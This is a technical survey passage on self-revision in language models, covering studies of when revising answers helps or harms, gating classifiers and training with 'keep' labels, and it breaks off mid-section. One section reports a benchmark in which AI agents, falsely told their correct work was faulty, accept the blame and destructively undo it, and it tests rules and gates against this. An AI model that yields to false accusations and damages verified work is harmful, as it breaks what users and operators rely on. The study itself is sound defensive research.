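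Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on an answer key, which the program used to stop revising once the answer was right. They removed the key and had each model answer a question, review its answer and answer again. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The models tested are now far behind the strongest.

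| | Keep | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered 200 of the GSM8K problems, and its correct answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round of revision, the drop that Reitich re-examined. Revision could have damaged 8 to 17 correct answers and repaired 0 to 9 wrong ones. The damage rate therefore falls in a fairly narrow range, 4.2% to 8.9%, but the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The perfect-gate ceiling could be anywhere from 95.5%, where no gate could improve on keeping every first answer, to 100%.

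Huang and colleagues also showed that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. In a test from an earlier paper, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use all of them. With that prompt, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Keeping the first answer is a fair baseline only if the first prompt explains the task as well as the revision prompt does.

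Newer models often gain from revising, though the gain depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In one task, SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong SAT answers and made none of its correct answers wrong, so its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

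On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. On multiple-choice questions from HLE, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to lose. The SAT runs also left out the separate critique step that the other runs included, so the task may not explain the whole difference in how often right answers became wrong.

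Gemini 3 Pro changed only about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones on the open-ended BBEH tasks. It had less room to improve, however, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

### Three policies in 82 settings

In September 2026, Zhang compared three policies for self-revision: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or use a gate to choose between the two for each question. The study tests 29 open-weight models, with up to 123 billion parameters, on three tasks. BoolQ has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, GSM8K has 1,319 mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause has 2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some models lack results on some tasks, so there are 82 settings (combinations of model and task): 28 for BoolQ, 28 for GSM8K and 26 for Corr2Cause.

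The gate is a small classifier that reads only the first response and information recorded while the model produced it. Its inputs fall into a few groups:

- the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote
- how far its preferred answer, such as "yes" or a particular number, led the alternatives
- the length of the response, and whether a limit cut it short
- whether a program could find a final answer in the response, and whether that answer matched the one the model rated most probable

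The model answers each training question twice. Comparing both answers with an answer key shows whether the second pass corrected a wrong answer (a repair) or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one (damage). One classifier learns to predict repairs and another learns to predict damage. Predicting repairs differs from predicting whether the first answer is wrong, because revising doesn't help if the second answer would also be wrong.

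Zhang tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. The latest version of the training program sets the threshold for revising by cross-validation, so each prediction it uses comes from a classifier that had not trained on that question. It then retrains the classifier on all the training questions and applies the same threshold to a separate test set.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of the 28 BoolQ settings, 10 of the 28 GSM8K settings and 9 of the 26 Corr2Cause settings. The policies ranked very differently across three of the settings.

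| | Keep | Revise | Gate | Gate minus keep | Gate minus revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 | +5.2 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 | +26.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 | 0.0 | −27.6 |

The gate was clearly the best policy in the first setting. In the second it barely improved on revising everything, and in the third it achieved none of the gain from revision. Across all results, the gate beat both baselines in 19 BoolQ settings but in only 5 on each of the other two tasks. In 20 of those 29 settings, it beat the better baseline by less than one percentage point.

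### What the gate adds to each baseline

Suppose a gate decides on N questions. Among the revisions it accepts are some repairs and some damage, and the same is true of the revisions it blocks. Compared with keeping every answer, only the accepted revisions change the score:

gate − keep = (accepted repairs − accepted damage) / N

Revising every answer lets through the blocked revisions as well:

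revise − keep = (all repairs − all damage) / N

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the blocked revisions:

gate − revise = (blocked damage − blocked repairs) / N

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising every answer corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones. The gate accepted 369 of the corrections and 24 of the harmful revisions, blocking 12 and 20 respectively. This left it with 345 more right answers than keeping every original answer and 8 more than revising every one. Zhang could not confirm that the two sets of counts come from the same run, but they reproduce the accuracies in the table.

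Nearly all of this gate's 26-point lead over keeping therefore came from the revision procedure. Comparing a gate only with always revising can also mislead. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 81.7% on Corr2Cause when it kept all its answers, 40.4% when it revised them all, and 80.5% with a gate. The gate beat always revising by 40 points but scored 1.2 points below keeping, so a developer would do better to switch revision off.

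The largest gains from revision may have little to do with models finding their mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 17.4% of the GSM8K problems at first, while in experiments by Yang and colleagues the older Llama-3-8B solved 71.0%. Zhang recovered the settings for one GSM8K run with a different model, and they allowed only 256 tokens per response. If Llama-3.1-8B had a similar limit or an unsuitable first prompt, the second pass may simply have given it more room to calculate.

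Qwen3-Coder's rise to 83.7% on Corr2Cause could be largely a shift towards "no", the more common answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored exactly 84.77% on this task before and after revision, as would happen if each gave that answer to every question. The revision prompt included an instruction to correct any answer that the premise did not justify, which may have pushed models towards "no".

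### How far to trust the gate results

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, mainly because the records are incomplete. They do not link every result to the gate settings that produced it, so nobody can confirm that each gate was tested only on questions outside its training data. Earlier versions of the program chose the threshold using the validation questions, so the reported accuracies would overstate the gate's performance if they came from those same questions. The records also list three gates as revising every answer, yet their accuracy differs from that of always revising, which is impossible if both figures come from the same run.

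The meaning of "revise" also varied between settings. Some GSM8K prompts had the model act as a verifier and reply KEEP or CHANGE. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after revision because its second pass changed nothing that affected the score. It replied KEEP 869 times, and the program defaulted to keeping in another 432 cases, so the always-revise baseline in that setting was almost the same as always keeping.

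The gates may also have learned to detect formatting problems rather than wrong answers. Zhang tried rules based only on formatting, such as whether the response contained a final answer. These beat both baselines in 15 of 23 BoolQ settings, while rules based only on confidence did so in 10 of 17. The program counts an answer it cannot read as wrong, so a second pass that only fixes the formatting counts as a repair. Zhang tested the two kinds of rule on different sets of models, so the comparison is rough.

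Zhang also chose one of the three policies for each whole setting. The chosen policy was less accurate than always keeping the original answer in 10 of the 82 settings. The study included no commercial models. It also did not test whether a gate trained for one model or task works on another, so each new use would need its own labelled questions.

### Deciding before the revision or accepting it afterwards

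Because Zhang's gate acts before the second pass, it avoided 71% of the tokens that revising every answer would have generated for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where revision nearly always helped, it avoided only 9%. These estimates exclude the computation needed to run the gate and process the second prompt, and Zhang did not measure time or energy.

A rule that acts after the second pass, like GuardedRepair's acceptance checks, saves none of these tokens. It sees both answers, but how much that could help depends on the setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a perfect gate would reach 46.3%, 2.7 points above Zhang's gate. Accepting or rejecting finished revisions could therefore gain at most 2.7 points, and it would lose the 9% token saving. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, it would lose a much larger saving.

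Another option is to have the model judge its own answers and revise only those it judges wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that this fixes more answers than it breaks. Over repeated rounds, however, the models became worse at recognising the right answers still under review. This is probably partly because the right answers that a model recognises leave the process early, so later rounds contain the ones it has already misjudged.

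### Putting prices on damage and computation

Zhang's formula for the value of a policy, relative to keeping every answer, includes both the price of damage and the price of computation:

value = P(revised and repaired) − λ · P(revised and damaged) − η · average revision cost

As before, λ is the weight on damage relative to repair. The last term is the average revision penalty over all questions, where kept answers have a penalty of zero. If a typical revision has a penalty of 1, η is the gain in accuracy needed to offset it. At η = 0.05, revising every answer is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

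Zhang did not vary these penalties, but the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K show their effect. The table gives each policy's value in percentage points.

| | λ = 1, η = 0 | λ = 3, η = 0 | λ = 3, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always revise | 25.5 | 18.9 | 13.9 |
| Gate | 26.2 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

The gate's lead over always revising grows from 0.6 to 3.6 points when damage is weighted three times as heavily as repair, because the gate helps mostly by preventing damage.

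A higher weight on damage (λ) can also make a gate worse than never revising. The gate for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ accepted 276 repairs and 106 damaging revisions, so it does worse than never revising once λ exceeds 2.6. Zhang lists such counts for 15 gates, and six of them would do worse than never revising at λ = 3. A developer who cared that much about damage would set a stricter threshold, so these six results do not rule out gating at λ = 3.

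A decision about whether to revise should take into account what else the same computation could achieve. One round of Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three calls to the model, and it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, they used three calls to generate separate answers and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 82.5%.

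### Testing whether a small change is real

Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers on GSM8K to 1,216 after revision. Zhang checked this run answer by answer and found that revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 correct ones. The other 1,261 answers were either right both times or wrong both times, so keeping and revising score the same on them. McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues also used, is based only on the 58 answers whose correctness changed.

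If revision made no difference overall, each changed answer would be as likely to be repaired as damaged. Among 58 changed answers, a split at least as uneven as 27 repaired to 31 damaged would then occur about 69% of the time, so the drop of four answers is no evidence that revision hurts this model. A split of 20 to 38 would have been much stronger evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur less than 3% of the time.

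Pairing each problem's answers before and after revision makes the test more sensitive. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points with pairing, compared with about 1.0 if the two accuracies are treated as coming from separate sets of 1,319 problems.

The test requires the number of answers that changed in each direction, which can't be determined from GPT-4's published totals of 191 and 183. If revision damaged 8 answers and repaired none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, which would be strong evidence against revising. If it damaged 17 and repaired 9, the totals would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time, which would be rather weak evidence.

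To compare a gate with always revising, an evaluator needs only the blocked revisions that would have changed the score. The gate for Llama-3.1-8B blocked 20 damaging revisions and 12 repairs. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the gate's 0.6-point lead over always revising may not be real.

McNemar's test accounts only for chance differences between the questions in the sample, not for the effects of a different prompt or a longer reasoning limit. About half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts (650 of 1,319) hit the 1,024-token limit before the reasoning finished, so the result is as much about revising unfinished reasoning as revising answers.

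### Instructions that presume an error

Some of the damage in early experiments probably came from the wording of the prompt. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt from earlier work: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." A model that takes this instruction literally has to find a problem even if none exists.

In one GSM8K problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it correctly noted that a pack of four lasts two days and so costs $2.50 a day. It then multiplied $2.50 by the 15 packs he needs instead of the 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

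More neutral wording reduced the harm in some cases but never produced a gain. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with GPT-4 Turbo, which started at 91.5% on GSM8K. After one round of revision, its accuracy was 88.0% when it was told that the answer might be right or wrong and asked to report serious problems, and 91.0% when it was only asked to verify the answer and explain. Llama 2 also lost least on GSM8K with the simpler request, but on CommonSenseQA the same request gave its worst first-round result, a drop from 64.0% to 24.0%.

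Zhang ran a more controlled comparison with 11 models on BoolQ. All prompts started from the same first answers, so only the revision instruction differed. The neutral prompt asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two other prompts urged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly, and two urged it to switch if it saw any plausible weakness in its reasoning.

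Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, but least with the neutral one, which was already fairly conservative. Stronger instructions to switch produced more repairs but increased damage by a larger amount. The two prompts that urged the model to keep its answer did not beat the neutral one. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between the prompts may be due to chance.

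### Agents falsely told that their work was wrong

A user can presume an error too. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied what AI agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in areas such as coding, server management and payments. The agent can edit files and operate services, so if it accepts the blame, it can cause damage within the test environment.

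Every scored run starts from work the team has verified as correct. In some tasks the agent did the work earlier in the same session, and in others it inherits the work with a record of why it was done. The agent then receives an accusation that describes a problem but no remedy. The files contain evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the dispute are on an outside system the agent cannot reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

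In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

The team measured whether the agent accepted the blame, whether it used the available evidence, and how much harm followed. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the first two from the record of each run, and its labels matched those of human experts in 85% and 88% of 60 audited runs, respectively. A separate program measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events after each run, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and calculating the share that failed.

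The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of six models from 2026 accepted at least part of the blame, damaged the work, or damaged it after making full use of the evidence. The models ran as agents in Claude Code, a program that gives a model access to files and commands.

| | Accepted blame | Damaged the work | Damaged it after full use of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
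| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7 | 60.0 | 1.1 |

Since all the work was correct at the start, the middle column is a damage rate, γ. The weakest models usually accepted the blame and then acted on it. The two Claude models rarely accepted it, and most of their damaging runs came after they had cited evidence that supported the work, so better reasoning about the evidence would not have prevented those failures.

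Agents did the most damage when the false accusation invoked an authority or appeared in the project's standing instructions. Across the 14 models tested, an average of 36% of the replayed events failed when it invoked an authority and 42% when it was in the standing instructions, compared with 11% when it was worded neutrally. Each task used only one combination of these conditions, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

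Agents were no less likely to damage work they had just done and checked than work they had inherited. They damaged about 39% of the work they had completed in the same session and 35% of the inherited work, although the average harm was slightly lower for the newly completed work. Grok 4.5's rate also varied with the program running it, from 27% in Claude Code to 43% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 48% and 50% in all four programs tested.

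Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to present new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before undoing verified work. The second was a gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the recent record suggested that the agent had accepted false blame or overlooked evidence.

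| | Accepted blame (%) | Damaged the work (%) | Replayed events that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39.4 | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Written rule | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Gate on destructive commands | 23.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Gate switched on by warning signs | 18.5 | 10.8 | 8.9 |

The written rule did nearly as well as the gates, which is surprising because general warnings to be careful had helped little in other experiments. One likely reason is that the rule specifies what evidence would justify a change. The gates still caught some cases in which the agent had accepted the blame and was about to act on it.

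The benchmark makes caution look less harmful than it would be in practice. Every accusation in it is false, so an agent that ignored them all would never damage anything and would get a perfect score for avoiding harm. Mao and colleagues suggest adding true accusations. Some true accusations would also depend on facts outside the workspace. In those cases, the written rule would stop an agent from undoing faulty work, and the gates would delay the repair until the user confirmed it again.

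## Supervised training with examples that need no edit

Training can teach a reviser the same restraint that written rules and gates impose on an existing one, if the training data includes outputs that should be left alone. Grammarly's corrector learned its "keep" tag from human corrections, which show where an editor left a word unchanged. Most other kinds of output have no such records, so a developer has to create the labels.

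### Labelling an output "keep" or "revise"

The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Run the base predictor on inputs that have known answers and were not in its training data.
2. Have the reviser revise every base output.
3. Score the base output and the revision with the same test.
4. Label the item "revise" if the revision scores higher and "keep" if it scores lower.
5. Train on these labels, then compare the result with always keeping and always revising on a fresh set of items.

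Skipping the second step and labeling every wrong base output "revise" would produce many misleading labels, because many of those outputs would still be wrong after revision. In Zhang's study, 708 of the 1,089 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B first got wrong stayed wrong, so 65% of the "revise" labels would have been misleading. For Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, the figure would have been 79%.

A failed attempt to repair a wrong output wastes only computation. A greater danger is that a gate trained on the shortcut labels can favour outputs that revision is more likely to damage than repair. Suppose one base output has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the reviser repairs 5% of similar wrong outputs but damages 30% of similar right ones. Revising it has a 3% chance of a repair and a 12% chance of damage. Another output has only a 30% chance of being wrong, but the reviser repairs 80% of similar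 wrong outputs and damages 2% of similar right ones. Revising that output has a 24% chance of a repair and a 1.4% chance of damage. A gate that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong would still revise the first before the second.

"Keep" can be the better label even when the right answer is known. *Robust ASR Error Correction with Conservative Data Filtering* (2024) describes language models fine-tuned to correct Japanese speech transcripts. The recogniser's transcript matched the reference exactly in about 34% of the training cases. Filters flagged 42% of the remaining pairs as noisy, either because the reference was no more natural than the transcript or because a model could not have inferred it from the transcript and its sounds. According to the survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), these pairs stay in the training data as no-change examples,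 which reduces over-correction, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of speech. On these figures, the share of no-change examples would rise from 34% to about 62%.

The developer also has to decide how to label ties. If both outputs are right, "keep" is the sensible label, because revising takes computation and may reword something the user liked. If both are wrong, a gate that acts before revision can also learn "keep", since revising would achieve nothing. But a reviser that learns by imitating text would learn to copy the wrong output, so the developer should drop that item or use a human correction as the target. Tiny differences in a continuous score such as COMET are mostly noise, so it makes sense to treat any difference below a set margin as a tie.

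The first step uses new inputs because a base predictor usually makes far fewer mistakes on data it has trained on. The reviser in the first worked example repairs 40% of wrong outputs and damages 3% of right ones. If the base predictor is right 99% of the time on its training data, revising 1,000 of those outputs yields 4 repairs and about 30 damaged outputs, so the labels favor almost never revising. If it is right 90% of the time on new inputs, revising 1,000 outputs yields 40 repairs and 27 damaged outputs, so revising everything would help. When new data are scarce, a developer can hold out each part of the training data in turn, as in LM-Combiner.

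### Three ways to express "keep"

A reviser can keep an output by writing it out again or by emitting a special "keep" token, or a separate classifier can decide whether to revise it.

| | Copying | Keep token | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output returned | a new copy, possibly with slips | the stored output | the stored output |
| Work needed to keep | writing the whole output | writing one token | running the classifier |
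| Adjusting caution after training | a penalty on new words | a threshold on the token's probability | a threshold on the classifier's score |
| Keeping only part of an output | yes | only with a token for each part | only with a decision for each part |

An ordinary language model can be trained to copy without being modified, but errors accumulate over a long output. If the model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, it reproduces a 200-token answer exactly only about 82% of the time. The model may also learn to copy everything, because even when a correction changes 3 tokens out of 200, the other 197 train it to copy.

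A keep token avoids copying errors because a program returns the stored output. But in an example that calls for a revision, the decision is one token followed by perhaps hundreds of tokens of new text, so it contributes very little to the training loss averaged over all tokens unless the developer gives it extra weight.

A separate classifier works even with a commercial reviser that only its vendor can retrain. Its training labels describe one reviser, though, so the developer should collect new labels whenever the reviser changes.

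### Weighting the examples

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Let q be the probability that a classifier gives to "revise". A loss that prices damage at λ times a repair is:

- for a repair, −log q
- for damage, −λ · log(1 − q)
- for a tie, 0

Among items that look alike to the classifier, the average loss is lowest when

q = P(repair) / (P(repair) + λ · P(damage))

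This value is above 0.5 exactly when P(repair) > λ · P(damage), which is the rule for deciding item by item. A reviser that writes text can use the same weights, with the revision as the target when it repaired the output and the base output as the target when the revision did damage.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 base outputs, of which 900 are right. Revising them all repairs 40, damages 27 and produces 933 ties. The classifier's only input is whether the base predictor's confidence was low or high.

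| | Items | Repairs | Damaged | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 30 | 7 | 163 |
| Confident | 800 | 10 | 20 | 770 |

If repairing a wrong output and damaging a correct one carry equal weight, the best policy is to revise the doubtful outputs and keep the rest, which gives 92.3% accuracy. Whether training produces that policy depends on λ and on how ties are handled.

| Training | q, doubtful | q, confident | Resulting policy | Accuracy |
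|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties ignored, λ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.33 | revise the doubtful | 92.3% |
| Ties labelled "keep", λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | always keep | 90.0% |
| Ties ignored, λ = 5 | 0.46 | 0.09 | always keep | 90.0% |
| Ties ignored, λ = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.56 | always revise | 91.3% |
| Repairs only | 1.00 | 1.00 | always revise | 91.3% |

Labelling the ties "keep" at full weight gives 960 "keep" labels and 40 "revise" labels, so a classifier that always predicts "keep" matches 96% of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would restore the best policy here, which is a reason to tune the threshold on separate data.

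The usual remedy for imbalance is to give the rarer label more weight until the two labels count equally, which here means giving each repair 24 times the weight. That also works in this example, but it makes the classifier revise wherever repairs are more common than their 4% average, even where damage is more common than repair, as in a group with 5% repairs and 10% damage.

Any λ between 0.5 and about 4.3 leads to the best policy in this example. A developer who considers damage five times as bad as a missed repair should keep every output here, but setting λ to 5 is a mistake when the two matter equally.

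### Aligner learns to copy before it learns to correct

Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Aligner*, 2024) trained a small model to rewrite chat models' answers to make them more helpful and less harmful. The chat models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all far behind current models. Aligner reads the question and the original answer, then writes a final answer, so it has to copy an answer to leave it unchanged.

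The team collected about 57,000 answers from open chat models. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised them according to written principles, leaving unchanged any answer that already met them. Training had two stages. In the first, the target was the original answer, whatever its quality, so the model learned to copy. In the second, the target was the corrected answer. The idea was that a model already able to copy would only need to learn how an answer and its correction differ.

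To test the copying stage, Ji and colleagues varied its size from 2% to 50% of the training data and measured the results on two sets of questions about harmful topics. A copying stage improved the final model, and they put the best size at 10,000 to 50,000 examples. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the sizes they tested, because half of the 50,000-item training set is only 25,000. They also say that the right size is difficult to find and would take more training runs.

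This ablation measured how much people or GPT-4 preferred the final answers, but it did not separately measure how often Aligner made good answers worse. The copying stage teaches a model how to keep an answer, but its targets include bad answers, so the model can learn when to keep one only from the unchanged answers in the second stage.

Aligner rewrote every answer in the main results, so they compare always revising with never revising. The score is the percentage of comparisons the revised answer won minus the percentage it lost. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner scored +17.5% for helpfulness and +26.9% for harmlessness on GPT-4's answers. Like a change in accuracy, this net score doesn't show how many answers revision made worse.

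The paper's most prominent figure, an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, matches the average across its tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. On the two sets of questions about harmful topics, the average helpfulness gain was 21.9%. On one of those sets, the same Aligner made Llama 2 70B's answers less helpful (−6.6%), though slightly less harmful.

Aligner often made large changes to the answers it was given. It more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers and cut that of Llama 2 70B's by about a quarter. In one example, a user was proud of having built a shelf from odd parts. Llama 2 70B congratulated the user and offered to help with any worries about the shelf's stability. The largest Aligner copied the congratulations, but then added that it was sure the shelf would be sturdy and ended with a long, rambling offer of support.

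Ji and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that is linked to correction. Strengthening or weakening it changed the amount of editing almost linearly, from near-copying to heavy rewriting. Like Unbabel's penalty on new words, this adjustment could make a trained reviser more cautious without retraining, but it would apply the same caution to good and bad answers.

The same Aligner improved GPT-4's results by 0.1% to 1.9% on mathematics, code and general-knowledge tests, which were unlike its training data. Ji and colleagues suggest that it tends to copy the original answer when a task is unfamiliar. The small changes in results fit this explanation, but counting unchanged answers would test it more directly.

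A later version, *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), moves the decision from whole answers to sentences. The chat model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the chat model continues from the result. The models that wrote the training corrections were told, "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good", which still encourages changes to acceptable sentences.

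Correcting an answer one sentence at a time protects its good parts when the bad ones are rewritten. A small corrector can also do more this way, because the larger model continues from each correction. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B's mathematics accuracy by about 3.5%. But a bad correction also affects every later sentence. In helpfulness tests, results improved over the first rounds of correction and then declined, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too wordy.

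### Training data without "keep" examples

North Small Translate, a translation model that Cohere released in 2026, also learned to revise drafts. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) explain in *North Small Translate* that one model wrote each draft, a stronger one edited it, and a language model scored both versions. This process is close to the labelling recipe except for the last step, in which Cohere kept only the pairs where the edit had improved the draft. It discarded drafts that the editor had left no better or had made worse.

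Cohere's filter prevents the model from learning bad edits, but it also removes every example in which the right decision was to keep the draft. The remaining data fits the "repairs only" row of the table, where nothing discourages revision. Cohere's filter deletes doubtful pairs, whereas the speech filter used them to teach the corrector restraint.

Cohere had many drafts that could have served as "keep" examples. After the first round of training, its model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, and the team dropped such documents from much of the training data as too easy. That makes sense for training a translator, since a model learns little from easy texts, but a reviser needs good drafts in its training data to learn to leave them unchanged. Many of the drafts it receives in use will also be good. When people checked another strong system's output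 on the 2026 WMT test set, 76% of the segments had no major error.

The same team did include such examples when training a model for a related task, following a client's glossary. They added irrelevant entries to half the glossaries because otherwise the model could succeed by using every entry.

Cohere offers an optional mode in which the model drafts a translation, marks the errors and then edits the draft. Editing raised the score on the 2026 test set from 83.6 to 84.4, but lowered the scores for following a glossary (89.7 to 87.9), translating a very long document (48.9 to 47.8) and preserving the structure of data files (93.7 to 93.3). These losses are consistent with a reviser that edits too freely, but Kocmi and colleagues did not compare this mode with a version trained on "keep" examples, so other causes are possible, such as an editing step that gives too little weight to the glossary.

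*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to right answers, training the model to rephrase them. The team had a model answer 10,000 mathematics or programming questions and checked each answer. About half were right. After a right answer, the model continued from a sentence saying it would rephrase the solution. After a wrong one, it continued from a sentence saying the answer was incorrect and it would start over. The team generated three revisions of each answer and kept 6,000 examples in which the revision was right.

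The prompt includes whether the answer is right, so the reviser never has to determine that. The filter also removes any rephrasing that makes a right answer wrong. This suits the method's purpose of improving the model's first answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after this first phase.

The phase also made the model better at revising. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, revision added 1.1 points before the phase and 5.0 points after it. But the model was still told whether its first answer was correct, so this test shows that it got better at fixing known errors and doesn't measure how well it chooses which answers to keep.

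Part of the training may teach that choice indirectly, because the model also practises writing the whole sequence from the question alone, including the sentence that announces a rephrasing or a fresh start. That sentence works somewhat like a decision token, and after the first phase the model began to interrupt and correct itself unprompted. But the only options were to rephrase or start over, so nothing taught the model to return an answer unchanged.

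### Trying every action from the same state

Scoring a translation before and after an edit is easy because both versions are available. When an agent books a meeting or changes a setting, its steps are harder to label because the effect of one step may appear only several steps later. The agent's log also shows only what happened after the step it took, not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

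Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, obtained the missing outcomes by copying the state of a simulated environment. In each copy, they forced the agent to take a different kind of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The unmodified agent then finished the task, and a program graded its success, the cost of the interaction and any serious error. This produced 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points.

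A small controller learned to predict these outcomes and to rank the actions. For each pair of actions, the ranking loss was zero if the predicted gap was at least as large as the real one, and otherwise equalled the shortfall. Ties did not count towards the ranking. The controller made better choices on held-out decision points when trained with the ranking loss added than when trained only to predict the outcomes.

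The controller made better choices at single decision points, but when it could intervene throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then added a rule that permanently returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points, and the score was 0.034 higher than with the agent alone.

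The labels explain part of this. Each one describes a single forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so they don't cover repeated intervention. The labelled actions also didn't include leaving the agent alone, so that option had to come from the stopping rule. The experiments could not distinguish the learned controller from a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often, so the fixed schedule may have done just as well. Serious errors also became more common wherever the team reported them.

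The labels were also noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the action labelled best changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even with the model at its least random setting. Averaging repeated trials would help, but it requires recording the size of each difference as well as its direction. In their example, an action has an 11% chance of gaining 0.9 and an 89% chance of losing 0.1. The action is slightly beneficial on average, but labels based on single trials would mark it as harmful 89% of the time, and a model trained with their ranking loss would learn to avoid it.

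A grading fault can do more harm than noise. On a second benchmark, the team stopped each trial after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark's grader gave zero to any task that had not ended naturally. Handing the task to a human was the only action that ended it at once, so no other action could score above zero. The trained controller chose the handover in all 6,771 decisions. If the team had not traced the cause, this could have looked like extreme caution, or like a controller that had learned nothing. A developer whose reviser always keeps the original output should check the labels for a similar fault before adjusting λ.

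### Better revisions or better decisions

Training on "keep" examples can also improve a model's revisions, so accuracy may rise even if the model gets no better at deciding when to keep an output. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to abstention training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. They compared it with selective answering, which leaves the model unchanged and withholds answers based on a separate confidence score.

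Their comparison fixes the share of questions answered and then counts errors:

errors left = errors before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

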